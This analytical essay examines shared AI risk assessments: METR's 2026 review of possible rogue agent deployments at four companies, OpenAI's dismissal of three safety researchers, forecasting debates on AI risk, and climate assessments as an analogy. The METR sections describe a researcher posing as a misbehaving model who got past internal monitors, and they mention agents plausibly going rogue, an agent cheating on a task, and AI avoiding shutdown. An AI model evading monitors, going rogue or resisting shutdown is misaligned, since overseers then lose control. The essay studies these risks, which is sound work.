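Pooling evidence helps most with rare behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents at every company do something alarming once in 20,000 sessions, and that each company has closely checked 10,000 sessions. The chance that a given company has seen the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000 ≈ 39%

There is then an 84% chance that some of the four companies have seen the behaviour and others haven't. They would disagree about whether it happens at all, even though each was reporting its own experience honestly. An assessor who can look at all 40,000 sessions has an 86% chance of finding at least one case. The calculation assumes that the four companies' agents are alike and that whoever checks a session notices the behaviour, so the real gain from pooling sessions is probably smaller. Still, METR drew on incidents that companies had reported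 to it privately, which rivals would not otherwise have known about.

A shared assessor can also confirm a fact about every company without publishing anyone's secrets. METR learned enough about the models' design to conclude that none of the four companies' best models could do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it down. The companies also told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, though this claim rests on their word. This information filled part of the gap that the companies' patchy disclosures had left for early 2026.

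An Anthropic employee had separately invited a METR researcher to spend several weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR inferred that the models of the time would find it very hard to defeat the monitors, because those models had to do such planning in writing that a monitor could read. The same might be true at Google, Meta and OpenAI, depending on how closely their monitoring resembles Anthropic's.

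METR asked four companies similar questions, so it could compare their answers. It chose to share little of that comparison, and acknowledges that it tried not to invite salient comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety. A company presumably knows from its private report how good its own monitoring is. Its customers and regulators know only that monitoring quality varies among the four, so a company with poor monitoring faces little pressure to improve it. METR could have published more without naming any company, for example by saying how many of the four had a given safeguard.

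Asking every company the same questions is valuable partly because the companies don't supply common questions themselves. In the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra observes that developers rarely make standard claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She worries that people are talking about "auditing" before they have agreed on what to audit. METR now proposes that developers give the public evidence on how to interpret their internal incidents, whether their agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up their research. If several companies answered those questions in the same form, readers could make the comparison that METR avoided.

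### Whether the companies accepted the conclusions

Taking part didn't commit a company to METR's conclusions. A company could approve the release of a fact and still reject what METR inferred from it. The companies had no power to approve the report, so its publication isn't evidence that they agreed with it.

The companies' later conduct is better evidence of their opinion of METR than of their views on rogue deployments. OpenAI brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. In October, Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access, saying it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. A company is unlikely to give such work or access to an evaluator it considers incompetent.

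The wider access may have had little to do with the May report, though. Anthropic had by then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI in September, after details of the breach had alarmed people in the field. The pilot probably made the arrangement easier to imagine, since both companies had already tried a version of it.

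### What METR could not see or publish

Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot for any reason, without any announcement. METR acknowledges that this makes accountability weak. If ten companies joined a similar exercise, two had alarming results, and one of those two left, readers would see one alarming case among nine and couldn't tell that a tenth company had taken part. People outside the 2026 pilot can't rule out that a fifth company started it and left.

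The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These choices seem unlikely to have reversed the main conclusions, which include the uncomfortable finding that agents could plausibly have gone rogue, but they probably made the four companies look a little better and a little more alike.

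The report doesn't cover xAI, Amazon or any Chinese developer. METR has tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without their makers' involvement, but such tests can't show how those companies use agents internally or how well they monitor those agents. A participating company that considers slowing down because of METR's findings therefore doesn't know whether the companies outside the report face the same problem.

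Sharing secrets with an evaluator also creates another place from which someone can steal them, and a small nonprofit becomes a more attractive target than its size would suggest if four rivals all send it their secrets. In a security update that August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

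The findings were also two months old when they appeared. METR had assessed the companies between 16 February and 16 March. It expected the results to go out of date, so it designed the exercise to be repeated regularly instead of tying it to product launches. By autumn, OpenAI researchers were investigating a drop in how well overseers could monitor the reasoning of Astra-class models. METR's reassurance had depended partly on that reasoning. METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

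### A second round with one company

METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026, but it appears not to have published a second report on all four companies by early December. On 5 November, it instead published a deeper study of a single company and a different hazard. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research, which could lead to systems that improve faster than people can oversee them.

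METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In the four-company report, by contrast, METR found that no undisclosed redactions were important to its conclusions. The difference probably comes from the subject, since a company can describe how an agent cheated on a task without helping competitors much, but the best evidence that AI has sped up research may also show them how to do it.

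So the rivals who most need convincing can't see the evidence. They have to decide how far to trust METR, which warns that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. METR did at least have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material, so a rival can tell which conclusions it is taking on trust.

METR had access to the same private evidence as Anthropic but disagreed with part of the company's assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement matters because a company's safety rules often depend on whether it has reached a threshold.

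### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He and Balesni had also led the 2025 paper in which researchers from rival companies asked developers to keep models' reasoning readable.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had violated protocols for sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company responded with a public statement and an internal memo after the three published a letter to its safety oversight groups. In the statement, OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said that an investigation had found violations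 of clear policies. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

The letter, which Korbak, Wang and Balesni titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gives a different account of each case:

- Korbak says that he tried to follow the rules as they then stood, during an investigation without precedent for which OpenAI was still writing its policies. He said separately that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.
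- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says that senior people at OpenAI knew of the work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had authorised access to an executive's email for recruiting, and says that OpenAI's IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

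All three deny leaking a story to The Information about new designs that are harder to monitor, and say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The public evidence doesn't establish which side is right. OpenAI hasn't said which policy each person broke, so outsiders can't check its account, and the three have an obvious interest in how their conduct looks. Wang's case, as she describes it, had nothing to do with METR. Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have shared something that a written rule forbade while believing, with good reason, that the investigation required it.

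The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. An outside assessor relies on staff to explain the documents and point out what is missing from them, and METR thanked employees at all four companies for their substantial effort in the pilot. An engineer who isn't sure which conversations with METR are allowed, and has just seen METR's main contact lose his job, will tend to say less. METR would then receive worse evidence even if OpenAI had never meant to restrict it. OpenAI also has a real interest in controlling what information is shared outside the company, and it can't sensibly let each employee decide alone which secrets to share. The three researchers asked for a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which is compatible with that interest.

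In September, OpenAI had already set out principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, gives more detailed terms, including protocols for publication, disputes and conversations with employees. It names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four embedded assessors. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it did not.

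Critics think the new rules are too restrictive. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list, so an unlisted employee with bad news about a model would have to let the company know about the conversation first. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

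Approved lists give staff some of the clarity Korbak says he lacked, because employees on the list know they may talk to an assessor. A better rule would let any employee raise a safety concern with an assessor in confidence, while keeping designs and training methods off limits. Assessors could then learn about problems, and OpenAI could still protect most of what it needs to protect. Balesni's work would need separate rules because he was negotiating with rival companies, which could use what they learned commercially.

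## Experiments on whether shared evidence changes minds

Companies rarely publish their estimates of a risk, so METR's findings could have changed minds inside all four companies without outsiders knowing. Researchers have measured such changes in other people, most thoroughly at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. The institute has twice brought together people who disagreed about AI and recorded their probability estimates before and after they argued.

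### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the chance of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other causes. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics and usually less than two years ahead.

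The participants worked in teams, refined their forecasts over four stages and wrote down their reasons. The organisers gave prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They couldn't reward accuracy about the year 2100, so for distant dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for accurately predicting the other experts' and superforecasters' answers. Reciprocal scoring gave everyone a reason to understand the other side, though not to agree with it.

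Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these median forecasts for AI:

| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | 0.38% |

(The figures of 6% and 1% that people sometimes quote for AI are the tournament's estimates of extinction from all causes together.)

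Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They consider this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence like good Bayesians. It is less puzzling if people looked for support for what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions where they would never be embarrassed by the result. In line with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

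The format may have contributed. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from mostly anonymous teammates, and another doubted that comment threads suited such a complex subject. The experts may also not represent their fields. Commenters pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common.

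The tournament's risk estimates are uncertain because the answer format may have affected them. When the institute surveyed the public, people who gave odds estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower than people who gave percentages did. An employee of the institute thought the format probably affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested this.

The groups agreed much more closely about how to allocate resources. Both gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent catastrophes, even though the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

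### Eight weeks of debate

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worrying about AI. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the worried experts.

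The participants read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's views and looked for questions whose answers might change both their minds. Most of the sceptics attended sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median worried participant spent 31 hours.

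| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse severe enough to last at least a million years. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release, not to anything the sceptics had told them. The project had no comparison group that followed the news without debating, so the debate's effect could be even smaller than the table suggests.

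Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 had not.

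Scholars who take part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects seem to change their minds more often. In a survey of such scholars, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. Several in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. These scholars could test their disagreements with experiments, which is impossible for predictions about the year 2100.

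### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

The main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's minds. The participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas, turned 33 into questions for quick forecasts and chose four for longer study. Most of the questions would have an answer by 2030.

One of the best questions for narrowing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

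A simplified example shows why a good question can have so little effect. According to Karger, the sceptics gave this finding about a 1% chance, but would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it were made. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried participant gives the finding a 50% chance, and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 25% to 30% if it were made and lower it to 20% if it weren't.

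| Answer by 2030 | Sceptic | Worried participant | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not yet known | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 |
| AI has these abilities | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| No such finding | 0.09% | 20% | 19.9 |

A bad test result would multiply the sceptic's estimate of the risk by ten. It would still widen the gap between the two participants, as in the earlier example of two companies reading the same test, because the worried participant's estimate would rise by more points. Only a good result would narrow the gap. The sceptic is nearly sure of a good result and so expects the gap to shrink to about 20 points by 2030, while the worried participant expects 24.5 points, which is hardly any change.

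The two sides also wanted different evidence. The worried group's strongest cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Rosenberg and colleagues infer that research that resolves one side's doubts often wouldn't persuade the other. Questions about near-term economic effects, though common in public debate, weren't strong cruxes for either side.

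METR's conclusion about small rogue deployments is closely related to the question about copying and shutdown but doesn't clearly answer it. A worried reader could count it as nearly a yes, while a sceptic could count it as a no because the companies could still have shut such deployments down.

### The next thousand years

Much of the dispute was about when AI would become dangerous. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group). But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

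The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severely bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being, so the groups could be closer here because of the longer period or the broader definition. The longer period probably matters more. A question about whether AI would kill over 60% of humanity before 2100 was also broader than extinction, but the medians were still 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the worried group.

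The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The worried group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. A report on AI can provide demonstrations, but it can't easily change how much weight a reader gives to theory.

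Participants also took cues from people they trusted. For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because a trusted peer's change of mind would signal surprising new information. If this holds in companies, an assessment that convinces one respected sceptic may persuade others who would have ignored the same evidence from a known pessimist.

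Several sceptics were concerned about the risk despite giving it a low probability. One regarded 1% as a high risk, and another thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying justified the same policies as a 25% chance.

### Whether the following years brought the groups closer

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

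| Result that AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each result was between two and four times as probable on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. The four results aren't independent, because unexpectedly fast general progress probably explains all of them. If they were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. The true ratio is much lower.

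The experts did better on AI, but they weren't necessarily right about extinction. They may have done better partly because they expected rapid change in general. They also expected faster change in green technology than the superforecasters did, and there they were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no meaningful correlation with estimates of long-term risk.

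The superforecasters appear to have learned from their misses. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It first asked them in the summer of 2025 how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and level 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with their answers nine months later. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups halved.

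On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. Their median forecast was that by 2028 an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, while the experts' median was 2030. The superforecasters also gave a higher probability (70%, compared with the experts' 62%) that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

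It is much less clear whether experts and superforecasters have converged on the risk of catastrophe. The median expert on the panel put the probability of an AI disaster that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The institute's summary gives no matching figure for superforecasters. Both expert figures are below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, but this doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the panel has different members and was asked about specific scenarios.

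A survey after the tournament suggests that forecasters who agreed about AI progress would still disagree about extinction risk. The organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

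Several years of evidence seem to have brought the groups closer on how fast AI is improving, and perhaps on harms of moderate size, but this doesn't show that they agree about extinction. Most of that evidence came from public events, such as the Olympiad result, rather than from a joint report. Both 2026 surveys closed before that summer's breach of Hugging Face, so they can't show how it affected anyone's estimates.

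### Telling people that scientists agree

Experiments on climate messages test a much lighter intervention. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov et al., 2024) showed some of its roughly 10,500 participants a short message saying that climate scientists agree humans are causing climate change. It measured the effect as *d*, the difference in average answers between those who saw the message and those who didn't, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of answers). If answers follow a bell curve, *d* can be converted into the share of the comparison group that the average recipient would outscore, where 50% means no effect.

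| Outcome | *d* | Share of comparison group outscored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate idea of how far scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52% to 54% |
| Worry | 0.05 (possibly zero) | 52% |
| Support for public action | No direct effect | About 50% |

The message had its largest effect on people's knowledge of what scientists think, and the effect shrank with each step towards wanting action. It was larger among people who had been less familiar with the message or had underestimated how much scientists agree, including people who trusted climate scientists less. A second version, which added that scientists consider climate change a crisis, worked no better.

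Developers can't use this message for loss of control, because experts' views on its likelihood still vary greatly. Staff at frontier developers also know the arguments already, and the message had the least effect on people who already knew it. But its largest effect was on what people believe others think, and that may matter more among companies than among the public, since some companies might slow down if they knew their rivals shared their worry.

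Longer, more personal exchanges can shift firmly held beliefs. In earlier trials, people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that answered their particular reasons with evidence, and their belief fell substantially and stayed lower. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* builds on those trials and found that such conversations still reduced belief when people thought they were talking to a human. The forecasters had personal conversations too, so a lack of tailored argument can't fully explain why they didn't change their minds. A more likely explanation is that people can look up the facts about a past event, while both sides of the AI debate had to extrapolate from facts they mostly shared.

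### From forecasters to companies

Companies might converge more than the forecasters did, because they have private test results to exchange. The forecasters had largely the same public information, so they disagreed mostly about how to interpret it.

However, AI companies have a financial reason not to concede that the superforecasters lacked. A company may have to delay its next model if it concedes that the model is dangerous, while a superforecaster who conceded a point to the worried side lost nothing and might have won a prize for good reasoning.

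Companies also decide collectively, so the average of individual estimates can be a poor guide to what they do. Suppose five executives decide by majority, and each would delay a model if the chance of disaster exceeded 5%. Their estimates are 0.5%, 1%, 4%, 6% and 20%, so they release it. A modest finding with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise the middle estimate from 4% to 5.9%, and a majority would then favour delay. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates would also grow, from 19.5 percentage points to 26.5. An experiment that measured only convergence would count this as a failure, even though the finding changed the company's decision. If the chief executive could overrule the others, the same finding might not change the decision.

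Panels of outside experts aren't a good substitute for AI companies' leaders in these experiments. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel in November 2025, the experts on it expected slower AI progress than the heads of AI companies did. An argument that persuades the panel may therefore start from assumptions that those leaders reject.

No published experiment appears to have given a shared assessment to the staff of several frontier developers and measured their estimates before and after. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to design. The companies could keep individual answers confidential, give the assessment to half the participants first, and ask everyone what they would do as well as what they believe. In a small pilot that offers a partial model, METR (2025) and the institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how far AI might speed up its own development,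 and with what effects on society, under several hypothetical conditions. Developers' staff could answer similar questions before a joint test.

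## Climate assessments and the oil companies

The oil industry can partly stand in for such an experiment, because a shared assessment of its main hazard has existed since 1990, when the IPCC published its first report. Lawsuits and journalists have since uncovered many of the industry's internal papers, so historians can compare what company scientists knew with what the companies told the public.

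### How the IPCC writes a report

IPCC authors are volunteers who assess published research and describe policy options without recommending any. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and an elected committee, the Bureau, chooses among them. For the sixth and latest full assessment, it picked 743 people from about 2,827 nominations, according to *How does the IPCC select its authors?* (IPCC, 2024). The Bureau tries to balance regions, disciplines and levels of experience. Experts from industry may serve, subject to a conflict-of-interest policy.

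The drafts go through three rounds of review:

1. Any expert who registers can comment on the first draft.
2. Experts and governments comment on the second draft and on the first version of a short summary for policymakers.
3. Governments send written comments on the final draft of the summary.

The sixth assessment received 206,478 comments. Authors have to give a written answer to every comment on the first two drafts. The IPCC (2024) states in *How does the IPCC review process work?* that it publishes those drafts, the comments and the answers with the final report. Anyone can therefore look up what a reviewer objected to and why the authors disagreed.

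Governments then meet to approve the summary line by line, with the authors present, but accept the much longer full report as a whole, according to the IPCC (2024) in *How does the IPCC approve reports?* Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, adds that the scientists can veto a change that misstates the science, and that governments are not supposed to reopen an approved summary in later climate negotiations. This makes it awkward for a government to dispute a sentence it has approved, and gives governments a reason to fight over the wording during the session. The scholarly chapter *Politics of approval* describes the session as their last opportunity to "contain, control or elevate" what the report means. Companies have no role in the approval, so an oil company may have an employee among the authors or reviewers and still reject the result.

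The authors also use a common vocabulary for probability. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the version that the fifth assessment used:

| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
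| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale expresses confidence, which depends on the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree about it.

Fixed terms stop one author from writing "likely" for 55% and another for 95%, but readers may still misunderstand them. *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, published by Shaping Tomorrow's World, recounts that Budescu and colleagues found several problems in how laypeople interpret phrases such as "very likely". The terms also cover wide ranges, which matters a great deal for catastrophes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate, the final medians were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the worried participants. Both count as "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, so the two groups could approve the same sentence while their estimates differed by a factor of more than 160.

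### The Global Climate Coalition and the 1995 report

The US National Association of Manufacturers founded the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989, before the first IPCC report came out. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) reconstructs the coalition's history from tax filings, congressional testimony, press reports and interviews. The founders were reacting to climate scientist James Hansen's warnings in the summer of 1988, which they considered very alarmist. They also wanted to avoid mandatory cuts like those governments had just imposed on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

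The coalition grew from 16 organisations to 79 in two years. Oil and gas made up only about 15% of its membership on average, while electricity, coal, steel and rail together made up 45%. But every major oil company was represented through the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association.

From 1990 on, the coalition argued that the science was too uncertain to justify action, that cutting emissions would damage the economy, and that developing countries would have to act too. Only the first argument depended on what scientists found.

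The IPCC's second assessment, published in December 1995, badly weakened it by concluding that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence on global climate".

That same month, the coalition had a draft science primer by one of its own experts, Lenny Bernstein of Mobil. According to Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*, Bernstein wrote that the basis for the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions was "well established and cannot be denied". He also found no convincing case in the theories of scientists who doubted the mainstream view, including Patrick Michaels and Richard Lindzen. The coalition's year-end bulletin cited both men anyway. Before releasing the primer, members removed the five pages on the doubters' theories and the passages that acknowledged areas of consensus.

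Brulle reads the draft as an admission that human-driven climate change was an established fact, but the quoted sentence is a little weaker because it concerns the *potential* impact of emissions. A member could have accepted it and still doubted that scientists had already detected the warming. It is much harder to excuse the coalition for promoting theories that its own expert had just rejected.

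The coalition then took part in a campaign against Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter behind the "discernible" finding. Critics accused him of deleting references to uncertainty for political reasons and evading peer review. An article in the Global Policy Forum's archive quotes the physicist Frederick Seitz, who alleged a "corruption of the peer-review process", and Santer, who replied that Seitz was attacking scientists to divert attention from their evidence. Bert Bolin, who chaired the IPCC, explained the changes and defended the process. Delegates to the climate negotiations mostly found the charges baseless, and in July 1996 the governments in the UN climate treaty endorsed the report. An IPCC official, who was hardly neutral, later called the coalition's effort "totally ineffective", but the governments' endorsement supports that view.

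At the same meeting, the United States dropped its opposition to binding limits on emissions. Edwards and Schneider write in *The 1995 IPCC Report* that nobody can know exactly how much the IPCC's report influenced this decision, although Tim Wirth, the American official who announced it, gave the impression that the report was the immediate cause. There is good reason to think the report mattered, because the American government had officially based its resistance to binding targets on scientific uncertainty, and a more confident report removed that stated reason. If the government had objected only to the cost, it could have accepted the whole report and kept its policy.

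### Why companies left the coalition

By Brulle's account, BP left the coalition in October 1996, ten months after the second assessment. In May 1997 its chief executive, John Browne, announced a new position in a speech at Stanford University. Browne argued that the time to consider climate policy was when the possibility of a link between greenhouse gases and climate change could not be discounted and society took it seriously, not when science had conclusively proved the link. He said BP had reached that point.

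BP mostly changed how much evidence it required before acting, and it could have done so without revising its estimate of the risk. The IPCC's report probably helped, since it made the possibility harder to discount and gave society a reason to take it seriously. But Browne's second condition is about public opinion, which matters to a company that needs customers, recruits and the goodwill of governments.

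Exxon had access to the same report and continued to question the science in public for well over a decade, so the report alone can't explain why BP changed its position. Much of the difference must come from something about the companies, such as their strategy, their leaders or the politics of their home countries.

Reputation seems to have mattered more in the later departures. Most of the major oil and car companies left over the following years, under pressure from shareholder resolutions and a campaign by the environmental group Ozone Action. Grist's *How the Global Climate Coalition derailed climate action* shows activists in devil costumes protesting Shell's membership at the company's annual shareholder meeting in May 1997.

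Membership in the coalition was also becoming less useful, so a company could leave and improve its image while giving up very little. In July 1997 the American Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, set binding emissions limits only for developed countries. A coalition official told Brulle that many American companies then concluded that the United States would never ratify the treaty and "turned their attention elsewhere".

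In March 2000 the coalition reorganised to admit only trade associations, so a company could drop out under its own name and still have its industry represented. It stopped operating in 2001, after President George W. Bush withdrew from Kyoto. White House talking points for a June 2001 meeting with the coalition credited its members with influencing his decision. The coalition closed largely because it had got what it wanted. Companies' earlier departures are weak evidence that they had accepted the case for cutting emissions.

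The clearest effect of the 1995 report was on industry's arguments. In late 1997 the coalition and several trade associations launched a $13 million advertising campaign against Kyoto, focused on petrol prices, harm to the economy and the exemption for developing countries. The coalition had used such arguments since 1990, but now it relied on them mainly because it could no longer plausibly attack the science. A shared assessment can change even a determined opponent's arguments, but in this case that wasn't enough to change American policy. Brulle notes that the government took no successful action to limit the country's carbon emissions while the coalition existed, though he also lists other companies, coalitions and think tanks that shared responsibility.

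### What Exxon's scientists projected

Exxon began studying global warming in the 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) evaluates the quality of that research. It identifies 16 temperature projections, dated between 1977 and 2003, in 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of these, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

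Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 at the latest. They counted a projection as accurate if the difference between forecast and observed warming was small enough to fall within the statistical uncertainty. The share that passed depends on how one counts:

- Ten of the 16 projections (63%) matched the observed warming over time.
- Twelve of the 16 (75%) matched after an adjustment for differences between the build-up of greenhouse gases that the scientists had assumed and the one that occurred.
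- Ten of 12 (83%) matched on the first test if each graph or table counts once, however many emissions scenarios it contains.

A vague forecast passes this kind of test more easily than a precise one, so Supran and colleagues also calculated skill scores. A score of 100% means perfect agreement with observations, and a score below zero means the forecast was less accurate than assuming no warming.

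| | Projections reported by Exxon's scientists | Academic and government projections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average warming per decade | 0.20 °C ± 0.04 | 0.19 °C ± 0.03 |
| Average skill score | 67%; 72% to 75% for the company's own models | 69% |
| Stated uncertainty | ±21% | ±16% |

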